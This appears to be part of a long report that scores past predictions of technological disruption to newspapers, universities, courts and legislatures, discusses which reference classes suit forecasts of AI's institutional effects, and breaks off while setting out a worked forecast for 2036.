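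The forecast that half of colleges would close has failed. The total would be only about a third lower than in 2012–13 even if, since 2020, every remaining for-profit had closed, private nonprofits had closed at 1% a year, no new colleges had opened, and the number of public colleges had not changed.

Horn and Christensen predicted in the *New York Times* in 2013 that the bottom 25% of colleges in every tier would disappear or merge within 10 to 15 years. This milder forecast has until 2028, but it will almost certainly fail too. Nearly 150 private nonprofit colleges, or about 9%, have closed in the past ten years. Mergers add to the total, but Horn cites a count of only 40 between 2010 and 2017, and just under half of those involved a public college. Hill calculated in 2019 that closures and mergers of public and nonprofit colleges would have to at least triple to reach 25% within a decade.

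By 2018 Horn had made the forecast easier to meet. He wrote that it was really about a failure rate, which included bankruptcies from which a college might recover. He also gave totals ranging from about 2,300 institutions to about 7,000 and let readers choose. Yet he expected the 200 most selective colleges to avoid failure, which is inconsistent with a forecast about every tier.

Horn defended the predictions as "directionally correct", even if they might be off. Closures did rise, from an average of 5.6 nonprofit colleges a year in 2010 to 2014 to 10.6 a year in 2015 to 2019, according to Muehlenbeck and Pineda. But they also found an average of 10.8 a year between 1991 and 1997, before online degrees mattered. The recent rise looks dramatic mainly because unusually few colleges closed in the 2000s.

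In 2015 the credit-rating agency Moody's made a forecast that was easier to check. It expected closures of four-year public and private nonprofit colleges, which had averaged five a year, to triple by 2017. Hill found that closures had not tripled. Federal figures did show 20 nonprofit closures in the academic year 2016–17, but Muehlenbeck and Pineda counted ten in 2017 and seven in 2018, so a forecaster whose data ended with the record year would have been misled.

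Muehlenbeck and Pineda class two older predictions as failed forecasts of doom, but one was at least partly right. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1997 that research universities would be gone within 30 years. That deadline is only months away, so he will almost certainly be wrong. Earl Cheit, a business school dean, wrote in 1971 that universities including New York University and Boston College were "headed for trouble". Muehlenbeck and Pineda report that both came close to closing during the 1970s, so Cheit was right about those two.

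### The last printed newspaper

The most quoted date for the end of the newspaper comes from a straight-line projection. Philip Meyer, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, plotted the share of Americans who read a paper in his 2004 book *The Vanishing Newspaper*. According to *The Mutation of Publishing since 1894*, he found that readership would reach zero by the first quarter of 2043 if the trend continued.

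Others dropped the condition or changed the date. Seton Hill University's *The News Business* (2008) quotes a *New Yorker* article saying that Meyer "predicts" the final copy will reach a doorstep in 2043. Murdoch (2005), in *The Challenge Of Becoming A True Digital Native*, told American editors that the line reached zero in April 2040. According to Huffington Post's *Anarchy in The U.K*, Bill Keller, then editor of the *New York Times*, gave the date as October 2044, but only if newspapers did nothing to change.

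Extending the decline in a straight line to zero gives very different dates depending on the data. In the same speech, Murdoch said that four in five Americans read a paper every day in 1964 and only half did in 2005. A line through those two points reaches zero in about 2073. In Pew Research Center's circulation figures, weekday sales fell from 54.6 million in 2004 to 20.9 million in 2022, and a line through those figures reaches zero in about 2033. Meyer's date has not arrived yet, and newspapers have declined at least as fast as he expected. But a product's last customers are usually its most loyal, so sales rarely fall to zero in a straight line.

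In June 2008 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, made an unconditional prediction. He told the *Washington Post* that within ten years there would be "no newspapers, no magazines that are delivered in paper form". When the interviewer questioned the date, Ballmer replied that it did not matter to his point whether it took 14 years or eight (Whoriskey, 2008, *Microsoft's Steve Ballmer unplugged*).

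He was wrong in 2018 and still wrong in 2022, when the 14 years ran out. He had repeated the forecast at an advertising festival in 2009, where Sellers (2009), in *Power Point*, wondered whether he really believed that her employer, Time Inc., would stop printing magazines by 2019. Time Inc. stopped being an independent company in 2018, when another publisher bought it and kept printing several of its magazines.

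Ballmer was right that readers would move online, but he misjudged who would pay. He expected online subscriptions to be rare because people would put up with advertisements to avoid paying. Newspapers now earn more from readers than from advertisers.

### Confidence around 2005

Newspaper publishers had good reasons to feel safe in 2005. Advertising income was at a record, and *Last Call at the ASNE Saloon* (Carroll, 2006) reported that the industry's operating profit margins averaged 19.3%, about double those of the largest American companies. John Carroll, a former editor of the *Los Angeles Times*, thought the figure was a bad sign because owners were keeping profits high by cutting costs, which left papers with less to offer readers each year.

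PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the accounting firm, expected American newspaper revenue to grow by 3.3% a year between 2005 and 2009, according to Newswatch's *The news for newspapers* (2005). Growth at that rate would have taken revenue from $59.2 billion in 2004 to about $70 billion in 2009. Revenue in 2009 was $37.6 billion, on Pew's figures, which are also the source for the 2004 total. Pew's totals include some online advertising that PwC left out, so the error was slightly larger on PwC's definition.

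PwC predicted growth even though it had identified a cause of the coming collapse. Newswatch's summary of PwC's report describes readers listing items for sale online and comparing prices there instead of looking at newspaper advertisements. PwC probably still expected growth because advertising had not yet fallen much. The recession that began at the end of 2007 made the forecast error larger, but it can't explain why the lost income never came back.

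In March 2006 the newspaper company McClatchy agreed to buy Knight Ridder, a larger chain, for $6.5 billion. McClatchy's chief executive, Gary Pruitt, defended the deal in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that newspapers and their websites together were reaching more people than before, which was "hardly the profile of a dying industry". His prediction can't be scored because he gave no date or specific result. Newswatch's *White Knight Turns Pragmatist, and Newspapers Tremble Again* (2007) reports that McClatchy's shares reached a 52-week low within a year. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

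Columbia Journalism Review's *Gary Pruitt Picks a Few Cherries* (2006) identified the flaw at the time: an online reader brought in much less advertising money than a print reader, so a newspaper's income could shrink even as its audience grew. The article was wrong to call Pruitt's description of Google as a competitor "simply silly," but it was right about almost everything else.

Some newspaper owners saw the danger of the internet early. In a 2005 speech, Rupert Murdoch called the industry "remarkably, unaccountably complacent" and included himself in the criticism. He also repeated Bill Gates's forecast that the internet would attract $30 billion a year in advertising within five years. American online advertising reached $26 billion in 2010 and almost $32 billion in 2011, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group. If Gates meant the United States, he was about a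 year early, and the forecast was one of the best predictions from the period. Murdoch still said he was confident about print, and in a later speech, quoted in Gawker's *Murdoch To Hacks*, he said that newspapers would "reach new heights".

PwC did much better once the fall had begun. In June 2009, its *Acceleration of Digital Transformation to Create Increasingly Fragmented Entertainment and Media Market* (PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2009) forecast that newspaper publishing would shrink by 5.9% a year until 2013. The figure appears to be for the United States, where Pew's totals fell by 6.5% a year from 2008 to 2013, so the forecast for 2013 was only about 3% too high. However, about three-quarters of the five-year fall happened in 2009, and half of that year had already passed when PwC made the forecast.

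### Stoll, Riepl and hopes for legislatures

The astronomer Clifford Stoll published the best-known prediction of survival in *Newsweek* in February 1995. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and no computer network would change the way government works. The Rumpus' *The Web Isn’t Nirvana* (2015) judges these three predictions "wrong on all counts", though it finds others in the column surprisingly accurate. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’ takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) calls the column a classic of wrongheadedness that people keep rediscovering.

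Clifford Stoll's 1995 *Newsweek* essay predicted that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and no computer network would change the way government works. His critics judge him too harshly, because the three predictions fared differently. Weekday newspaper circulation fell by 64% between 1995 and 2022, so he was wrong about newspapers for most of the people who then bought one. He was right about CD-ROMs and teachers. Whether he was right about government depends on what counts as a change in how it works. Networks changed the way people file lawsuits and petition Parliament, but legislatures still pass laws much as they did in 1995. *Newsweek* itself is an awkward example for his critics, because it stopped printing at the end of 2012 but started again in 2014.

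In a 1913 study of how news travelled in the ancient world, the German newspaper editor Wolfgang Riepl argued that a new medium never completely and permanently replaces a well-established one. The older medium finds other uses instead. Theatre survived film, for example, and radio survived television. The claim is hard to refute because any remaining use, however small, counts as survival. Taken literally, it still has exceptions. Western Union sent its last telegram in 2006, and printers took nearly all commercial book copying from scribes. Riepl was also writing about media rather than institutions, and a medium can survive while the organisations that depended on it go bankrupt.

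In his column, which The Next Web (2010) quotes at length, Stoll mocked optimists who expected "electronic town meetings" and thought digital networks would make government more democratic. One of them was Al Gore, then vice-president, who said in a 1994 speech that global networks would bring about "a new Athenian Age of democracy". Newt Gingrich hoped that putting congressional documents online would shift power from lobbyists to citizens.

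Newt Gingrich hoped that putting bills online would shift power away from lobbyists, but he set no deadline or measure of success. Congress put its bills online in 1995, and anyone can now read them for free. Reported lobbying spending still grew faster than inflation, from about $1.4 billion in 1998 to more than $4 billion a year in the 2020s. Spending doesn't measure influence directly, but this growth doesn't suggest that lobbyists lost power.

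### Collections of predictions

A few researchers have tried to collect predictions more widely. Elon University, working with Pew, built a database of more than 4,000 statements made in the early 1990s about the internet's future, including Stoll's. Each entry lists the speaker, the quotation in context, the publication and the topic.

Elon University's database shows what people expected, but calculating a success rate from it would take much more work. The entry for Chris Hutchison, who taught at Kingston University in England, shows a typical difficulty. He wrote in 1995 that the traditional residential university "may arguably be an impediment to appropriate learning". The entry has no deadline or score, and nobody could score it, because "may arguably" is compatible with any outcome.

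*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues, compares early expectations of the telephone's social effects with what happened. The better forecasts tended to come from people who thought about the market as well as the technology. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, told investors in 1878 that wires would one day connect homes and offices through central exchanges, while others imagined using the telephone mainly to broadcast concerts. Bell also had the means to help his prediction come true. The study covers a single invention that succeeded, so it can't show how often forecasters are right about inventions in general.

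Only one figure resembles a base rate. Odlyzko, citing a book by the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars, writes that only about 20% of experts' documented predictions about technology were accurate. He adds that most erred by expecting too much. His examples include weather control, underwater cities and personal helicopters.

Schnaars's 20% figure is a poor guide to how institutions will fare, because he was mainly interested in whether new products would sell. Printing, the telegraph, radio, television, the internet and social media had all found users before they changed the press or the courts. Many of the predictions Schnaars studied failed because too few people bought the product, and that risk has already passed when a forecaster asks what a successful technology will do.

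Odlyzko also gives examples of forecasters who underestimated the pace of change. A 1991 report for the American Physical Society predicted that journals would not be widely available electronically until around 2020, but by 1998 the society was about to have all of its own journals online. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider did far better in 1965, when he extrapolated trends in computing and storage and concluded that digital libraries would be practical by about 2000.

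### Why famous failures mislead

People remember predictions that turned out to be funny. *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet* (Tait, 2016) opens with Stoll's column, as such lists often do. Licklider's forecast rarely appears anywhere, because a prediction that came true seems obvious in hindsight.

A list of failures can't show which kind of prediction is less reliable. Suppose 20 of 100 predictions of collapse come true, along with 80 of 100 predictions of survival. If an editor picks the ten most amusing failures of each kind, readers will conclude that both kinds are equally unreliable, although the predictions of collapse were wrong four times as often.

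A prediction's fame also depends on when someone compiles the list. In 1900, Bennett's warning about newspapers would have seemed laughable and Riepl's confidence sensible. A century later, Stoll's faith in newspapers seemed laughable, and Readex could present Bennett as ahead of his time.

### Four kinds of error

The predictions below are also a selected sample, and several were included because they are famous. They can show how forecasters go wrong, but the share of each type of fault may differ among predictions in general. Each prediction is classified by the fault that did most to make it inaccurate.

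| Prediction | Deadline | Score | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collapse or decline** | | | |
| Johnson, 1781: lectures are unnecessary | None | Unscorable | Too vague |
| Bennett, 1845: most newspapers will die | None | Unscorable | One function taken for the whole |
| Edison, 1913: films will replace textbooks | "A few years" | Wrong | One function taken for the whole |
| Noam, 1995: universities will lose their central role | None | Unscorable | One function taken for the whole |
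| Drucker, 1997: research universities will disappear | 2027 | Almost certainly wrong | One function taken for the whole |
| Meyer, 2004: no newspaper readers if the trend continues | 2043 | Pending | None yet |
| Ballmer, 2008: no printed newspapers or magazines | 2018 | Wrong | Right direction, wrong date |
| PwC, 2009: newspapers to shrink by 5.9% a year | 2013 | Right | None |
| Christensen, 2011: half of colleges bankrupt | 2026 | Wrong | Right direction, wrong date |
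| Horn and Christensen, 2013: a quarter of colleges gone or merged | 2028 | Almost certainly wrong | Right direction, wrong date |
| Moody's, 2015: college closures to triple | 2017 | Wrong | Right direction, wrong date |
| **Survival or improvement** | | | |
| Riepl, 1913: new media don't replace old ones | None | Unscorable | Too vague |
| Gore, 1994: a new age of democracy | None | Unscorable | Too vague |
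| Stoll, 1995: newspapers are safe | None | Unscorable, but looks wrong | Income ignored |
| PwC, 2005: newspapers to grow by 3.3% a year | 2009 | Wrong | Income misjudged |
| Pruitt, 2006: newspapers are not dying | None | Unscorable, but looks wrong | Income ignored |

Some forecasters correctly see that a technology can do part of an institution's work, but mistake that part for the whole. Bennett saw that the telegraph would carry news faster than newspapers could, but he overlooked printing and delivery. Drucker saw that universities could send lectures off campus cheaply by satellite and video, but he gave too little weight to degrees and laboratories. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by listing everything the institution does and asking who pays for each part.

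Forecasters who ignore income make nearly the opposite mistake. Pruitt was right that newspapers still had readers, and Stoll was right that a database was a poor substitute for a morning paper. Neither considered what would happen if newspapers kept their readers but lost their classified ads. In this sample, every error about income came from someone predicting survival.

Predicted dates go wrong partly because different groups move at different speeds. Odlyzko observed that a technology spreads quickly when a few powerful people can impose it, or when customers and colleagues force each other to switch, and slowly when millions of people must each change a habit. The physicists' society could put its journals online with one decision. For Ballmer's prediction to come true, tens of millions of readers had to give up paper, and many didn't want to. Advertisers could move a whole year's budget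 at once, which helps explain why newspapers' income fell much faster than their readership.

Vagueness is the most common fault when each prediction can have more than one. Seven of the 16 predictions have no deadline. Eight of the 11 predictions of collapse or decline have a deadline, but only one of the five predictions of survival does. Predictions of collapse or decline are therefore easier to prove wrong. Someone can predict that universities will survive without saying for how long, or what they would have to lose for the prediction to be false.

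The most common error in the dated predictions was to expect too much change too soon, and the coded history is consistent with this. None of the 23 usable pairings of a technology with one of the four institutions has reached level 4, so a forecaster who always predicted that the institution would not collapse would have been right every time, partly because the institutions were chosen from those that still exist. But a forecaster who also predicted that no institution would gain or lose a main function, source of income or large share of power would have been wrong in four cases, all involving the press.

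## Which past cases resemble AI

Four of the 23 coded cases reached level 3, so a forecaster might give AI about a 17% chance of changing an institution that deeply. But a forecaster who thinks AI mainly resembles the internet would count different cases, as would one who thinks the history of universities is the best guide to their future.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, adapt a definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek. The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, A and B, neither of which contains the other, and an outcome is more common in one class than in the other:

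P(outcome | A) ≠ P(outcome | B)

One of their examples is an old puzzle about gatecrashers. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. His chance of having paid is 1% if we judge him as a member of the crowd, 67% as a Canadian and 90% as a scout. (These particular numbers happen to solve the puzzle. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people who paid, but only ten did, so one of them was both, and that can only be Alfred.)

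Roth and Tolbert trace the usual advice to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1949 recommended the narrowest class for which reliable data exist. An insurer with millions of customers can narrow the class from all women to 60-year-old women who smoke and still have enough data. But a forecaster who asks whether AI will change universities at level 3 runs out of cases after very little narrowing.

| Class | Cases | At level 3 today | Share |
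|---|---|---|---|
| Any technology, any institution | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| Any technology, universities | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Internet and social media, any institution | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Internet and social media, universities | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Two cases are too few to be reliable, because an outcome that occurs half the time would be missing from two independent cases a quarter of the time. The choice of class matters even more for the press, where four of the five cases reached level 3.

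Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions at once. If two models of hospital readmission disagree about thousands of patients, researchers can see what happened to them and correct at least one model. That remedy doesn't help with a single event, such as the arrival of AI in American universities.

### Media and general-purpose technologies

Using the 23 cases to forecast AI's effects assumes that AI resembles a communication medium. Like print and television, AI makes information cheaper to get and send, and the press, universities, courts and legislatures all work mainly with information. If this is the relevant similarity, AI should lead to new rules and procedures in most institutions and to deeper losses in the press.

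*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) adds a much longer history of alarm about such technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and printing, the telephone and the internet each caused similar fears. The paper treats this record as a reason to be cautious about new alarms, but it leaves out alarms that proved right, such as warnings that the internet would hurt newspapers.

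The same paper identifies the main weakness of the comparison with media. Print and television stored or carried the results of people's reasoning, while AI can do some of the reasoning itself. It can write a student's essay or a plaintiff's complaint, which no earlier medium could do. The paper says agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of many steps, is the first technology to do some of people's reasoning. That overlooks the calculator, one of the paper's own examples, although a calculator only does arithmetic.

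Many economists instead group AI with steam, electricity and computers as a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) defines this as a technology that most industries can use, that keeps improving, and that leads to other inventions. AI meets all three criteria. The best-known forecast from this class comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". Narayanan writes in slides that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

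The forecast is for slow change because organisations take longer to change than products do. In an account published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, early users first work out what a product is good for and how to avoid its risks. Then whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to adapt, and this takes the longest. Factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

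*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) tries to measure these delays. It counts 14 years from Edison's lamp and first power station to the Niagara transmission line, which it treats as electricity's first usable product. For both computing and AI, it counts only six years from the breakthrough to the first usable product, and about four more for the product to become a mass standard. The AI figures depend on treating GPT-2, a 2019 language model that few people outside research used, as the first usable product. Using GPT-3, from 2020, instead would change them to about eight years and two.

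Workers started using electricity, personal computers and AI before their firms adopted them. Similarly, students and lawyers started using chatbots before universities and courts wrote rules for them.

General-purpose technologies are more useful for predicting when institutions will change than how. Most of electricity's effect on how courts work, for example, came through the telegraph, radio and television, which the 23 cases already include. Economists also tend to call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread widely, so the class leaves out technologies that looked promising and failed.

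*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, since a very unusual technology could also start slowly. It weakens the forecast about timing less, because that forecast depends on how quickly organisations can change rather than on what kind of technology AI is.

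### Machines that replaced skilled workers

Newspapers have already replaced one skilled trade with computers. For most of the twentieth century, compositors set each page in metal type. Newspapers switched to computer typesetting in the 1970s, and the *New York Times* printed its last edition from metal type in July 1978. The trade almost vanished, while the papers cut their costs and otherwise operated much as before.

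If AI belongs with computer typesetting, occupations will shrink inside institutions that otherwise change little. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* similarly compares current employment in computer services with the long decline in clerical work. It also cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with the 13% estimate described earlier. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it.

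The comparison with typesetting works only for jobs that are not central to the institution. A newspaper can do without compositors, but a court whose judges no longer decide cases has lost its main function. Laws also protect judges' jobs, while compositors had no comparable protection and reporters have none. Typesetting software did only one kind of work, so a compositor could retrain for a related job, but AI may be learning to do that job too.

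AI also differs from past cases in its effect on training. Editors and judges start out as junior reporters and lawyers, so an institution that gives most of its beginners' work to machines could run short of experienced people 20 years later. Its closure figures would not reflect this problem in the meantime.

### Markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and an election result condenses the opinions of voters. Both leave a great deal out, but people can act on them. A large model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing, and lets people rearrange it in ways that a library catalogue can't.

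Farrell and colleagues think steam and electricity are the wrong comparison for AI, because those technologies affected culture without being cultural themselves. If AI belongs to the class they prefer, it would bring large changes that help some people and harm others. New institutions would then have to limit the harm, as libel law and peer review did for print and deposit insurance did for banking. People had to fight for these protections. Farrell and colleagues also expect conflict over money between people who produce information and companies that distribute it, as has already happened, they note, with local newspapers.

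The class is hard to use for forecasting when disruption will happen. Bureaucracy has no clear starting date, so its adoption lag can't be measured, and Farrell and colleagues say they don't yet know whether AI's effects will be as large as those of print or markets. But the comparison raises a possibility that the media cases leave out. Courts and legislatures also turn scattered information into decisions, so AI could compete with them for that work as well as change how people communicate with them.

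The likeness is weakest where AI acts without a person directing each step. A program can research, write and file a lawsuit, which no price or census can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the article, rejects the idea that large models are developing into agents with their own motives, but the likeness weakens even if AI systems have no such motives.

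### A technology without precedent

Some people conclude that AI has no adequate reference class. If they are right, a forecaster has to take the inside view, as Hartzog and Silbey largely do.

People who think AI is unprecedented may still find comparisons useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed academic comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, and found that scholars use them for several purposes that don't depend on the two being alike. This may explain why scholars still make the comparison despite the obvious objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology and AI is a general one. Such an analogy can help people think about treaties, but forecasters can't get a base rate from it.

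Each case pairs a technology with an institution, so even if AI is unprecedented, the institutions are familiar. Judges will still wait for suitable cases, and legislators will still need majorities. Forecasters who relied on a technology's properties also have a poor record with these institutions. Bennett understood the telegraph but misjudged what newspapers would keep, and Noam understood computer networks but misjudged what universities would keep.

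Communication media are therefore the best class to start from, because only they have a record of effects on these four institutions. General-purpose technologies and replaced trades can help a forecaster adjust the result.

### Comparing the parts of a technology

"AI is the new printing press" could mean that AI will spread information, weaken established authorities or speed up cultural change. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose breaking such comparisons into three parts. The site is the human activity the technology affects, the governing logic is the principle it works by, and the mechanism is the physical or computational process that carries out that principle.

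They then separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on what people choose to do. For printing, their structural consequence is the ability to make thousands of identical copies. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also needed translations into local languages and princes willing to protect the reformers. The two kinds are not always easy to separate. As Johns pointed out, early printers often changed pages partway through a print run, so whether copies were identical depended partly on how carefully printers worked.

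Qadri and colleagues apply the framework to finding and summarising information. Courts depend on both. The table below compares two ways of finding the law that supports a claim.

| | Printed law reports | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Finding legal authority | Finding legal authority |
| Governing logic | Pointing to a source | Producing a likely answer |
| Mechanism | Numbered pages, the same in every copy | Predicting text from patterns in other text |
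| Structural consequence | Anyone with the book can check the page | The answer does not come from one traceable source |
| Contingent consequence | Which reports judges accept | Who must check a filing, and who pays for mistakes |

AI partly reverses one effect of printing by making it harder to trace a legal claim to its source. In the writing of complaints, AI is more like printing because it lets many more people produce a formal document cheaply. Whether AI resembles the printing press therefore depends on which part of a court's work is being compared.

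Charlotin credits better models for the fall in new cases of invented citations during 2026, which suggests that some problems that look structural are not inherent in the technology. Qadri and colleagues would reply that adding citations to a model's answer doesn't restore the link between the answer and its sources. That is a fair point, since citing a real case at the end of a paragraph doesn't prove that the argument came from it. Courts partly address this by making a lawyer sign the document and answer for it, though this works less well for people who represent themselves.

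Qadri and colleagues accept that people can dispute which consequences are structural and which are contingent. For example, a model may be hard to inspect because of how it works or because companies choose not to publish their training data. The distinction still helps a forecaster choose evidence. How a technology works is good evidence about its structural consequences, but for contingent ones the forecaster needs a record of what institutions did in similar situations.

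### Choosing the class that suits

With so many classes available, people can pick the one that gives the answer they want. A publisher who wants to reassure investors can cite radio, and a critic can cite Craigslist. Forecasters call the resulting argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he thinks the term "outside view" makes this worse. He lists other uses of the term, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction, and guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The good record of reference class forecasting then lends credibility to methods that nobody has tested in the same way. He recommends dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method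 instead.

Kokotajlo accepts reference classes but wants a higher standard for them. He calls a comparison an analogy if the sample is small or the likeness is weak. By that standard, the 23 cases are closer to analogies than to a reference class like Flyvbjerg's 172 road schemes, especially since the 23 involve only six technologies.

In a critical review posted below the essay, a reviewer argues that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term, and would rather ask people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo calls this "very sensible" but stands by his stronger version. Another reader keeps both terms for a simpler distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from causes, which is close to how Kahneman and Tversky used them.

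Forecasting tournaments are a better answer to the objection that the choice of class makes the method worthless. Contestants asked whether a country will have a coup next year must decide for themselves whether to look at past coups in that country, in its region or under similar governments. The best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it, according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. This habit would not serve them so well unless they often chose reasonable classes.

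That evidence applies only partly to AI and institutions. Tournament questions usually have an answer within a year or two, so contestants find out when they have chosen badly. Someone forecasting the state of universities in 2036 has to wait a decade for a single result to learn from.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used many reference classes to make a starting estimate of the chance that AI more capable than humans would cause human extinction by 2070. His classes included asteroids and other known threats, earlier inventions, defective products and the arrival of new species more capable than existing ones. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

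This wide range shows where the disagreement comes from, though it can't settle the argument. The known threats all gave 0.056% or less, while one measure of how many species died out after a more capable one arrived gave 67%. People who compare AI with the arrival of humans should therefore be much more worried than people who compare it with asteroids, and the two groups can argue directly about which comparison is closer.

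Freitas-Groff also found that the averaging method made a large difference. His weighted average for species extinctions was 6.7% with the arithmetic mean but 0.5% with the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few high values.

For outcomes that have never happened, such as human extinction from an invention, he used a standard statistical correction. If an outcome occurred s times in n cases, the estimate is:

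(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The correction prevents a forecaster from assigning zero probability to an outcome just because it hasn't happened yet. The six university cases, none of which reached level 3, would give 0.5 / 7, or about 7%. The two involving the internet and social media would give 0.5 / 3, or about 17%. The narrower class gives a higher figure only because it has fewer cases, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

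### The Church and the copyists

The record contains only institutions that survived, so even a forecaster who uses every case in it will miss some that fared worse. It leaves out the Catholic Church, which lost its near-monopoly on religion in western Europe after printing arrived, and the copying of books by hand, which almost disappeared.

Scribes could not compete with printers on cost. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) reports that a good scribe in the 1480s could charge one florin to copy 20 pages. In 1483 the Ripoli press paid three florins to set 20 pages of Plato in type and printed almost 1,000 copies. Three handwritten copies would have cost as much as the typesetting, although the printer also had to pay for paper and working the press.

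Monks copied books as a religious duty as well as to fill their libraries, so price was not their only consideration. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote a defence of copying by hand, arguing that parchment would last far longer than printed paper. He had it printed two years later. Many monasteries invited printers in rather than resist the change.

The Church at first looked like one of printing's main beneficiaries. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that it was among the biggest early customers, ordering indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. An observer in 1464, or even in 1500, would have seen the Church using the press to do the work it already did. Martin Luther published his criticisms in 1517, and German cities began passing laws to reform their churches in the 1520s, about 70 years after Gutenberg.

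Printers then spread Luther's ideas quickly. The 30 works he wrote between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies. But cities with presses may have been readier for Protestantism anyway, because they were larger, more literate or more independent of princes and bishops. A simple comparison of cities with and without presses would not separate the effect of printing from the effects of these other differences.

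The economist Jared Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to separate the press's effect on religion from the effects of literacy or wealth. Printing spread outward from Mainz, so nearer cities were more likely to have a press by 1500. The method works if distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

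In the working paper, the effect of printing fell from 52 percentage points in 1530 to 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. Rubin suggests that politics mattered more later, and that printing had by then reached many of the cities that had lacked it. The weakest part of the method is the assumption that a city's distance from Mainz affected its religion only through printing. Preachers also carried Protestant ideas from city to city, and Luther's Wittenberg is only about 250 miles from Mainz, so some of the apparent effect could come from living near other Protestants.

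The number of competing printers in a city mattered, as well as the presence of a press. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) classified religious books as Protestant or Catholic by their language. They explain in their LSE article that Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers were competing just before Luther's criticisms appeared. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and welfare.

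Business interests help to explain which printers published Luther. City councils were valuable customers and were at first hostile to the reformers, so a printer with official work had a reason to avoid Luther, while a rival without any could profit from him. Most printers were happy to work for both sides, and some published both Luther and the Pope's condemnation of him in the same year.

Prosperous or rebellious cities might have attracted both more printers and more Protestants. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at what happened after printers died, since the deaths came at more or less random times. A death weakened the printer's firm, broke up agreements between firms and let newcomers in. They found an effect in the same direction. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that competition mattered most in cities with the least legal freedom from feudal lords.

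On the depth scale, the Church would score 1 in 1464 and 3 today, since it lost a large share of its power but survived. In places such as Sweden, where a Protestant church took over its role, it would score 4. Copying by hand is the scale's example of level 4. Adding the Church and the copyists to the record raises the share of cases at level 3 or higher from 17% (4 of 23) to 24% (6 of 25), with one of the 25 at level 4.

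The new total has its own bias, because historians remember the Church and the copyists for what printing did to them. A fair sample would start with a list of every institution that depended on written documents in 1450, made before anyone checked what happened to them. The list would include notaries, who wrote and certified contracts by hand. They still certify contracts in much of Europe, but hardly anyone cites them as evidence about printing.

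## A worked forecast for AI

This section forecasts the level of disruption, on the depth scale, that AI will have caused in each of the four American institutions by 31 December 2036. ChatGPT will then be just over 14 years old, the age at which the older technologies were first coded.

A change counts only if AI is its main cause. For example, if newspapers keep closing at the latest rate, the press will reach level 4 before 2036, but the main cause will be the internet, so the change won't count for AI. Levels 2 and 4 are fairly easy to recognise, but level 3 is harder and needs a test for each institution, set before the results are in. Large gains would count too, but the tests below cover only losses, because most of the disagreement is about those.

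| Institution | What would count as level 3 |
|---|---|
| Press | AI costs news organisations a quarter of their 2022 income after inflation, or becomes most adults' main source of news |
| Universities | AI costs universities a quarter of their students or tuition income, or most large employers accept AI-taught credentials in place of degrees |
| Courts | AI settles a quarter of civil or criminal cases without a judge or jury weighing the merits |
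| Legislatures | AI systems, or officials relying on them, take over a large share of the decisions on laws and spending that elected members now make |

The test for legislatures is the vaguest, because nobody keeps a count of who really makes such decisions.

### The 23 cases together

Each cell gives the level 14 years after first commercial use, followed by the level today.

| Technology | Press | Universities | Courts | Legislatures |
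|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Not usable | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 |
| Telegraph | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
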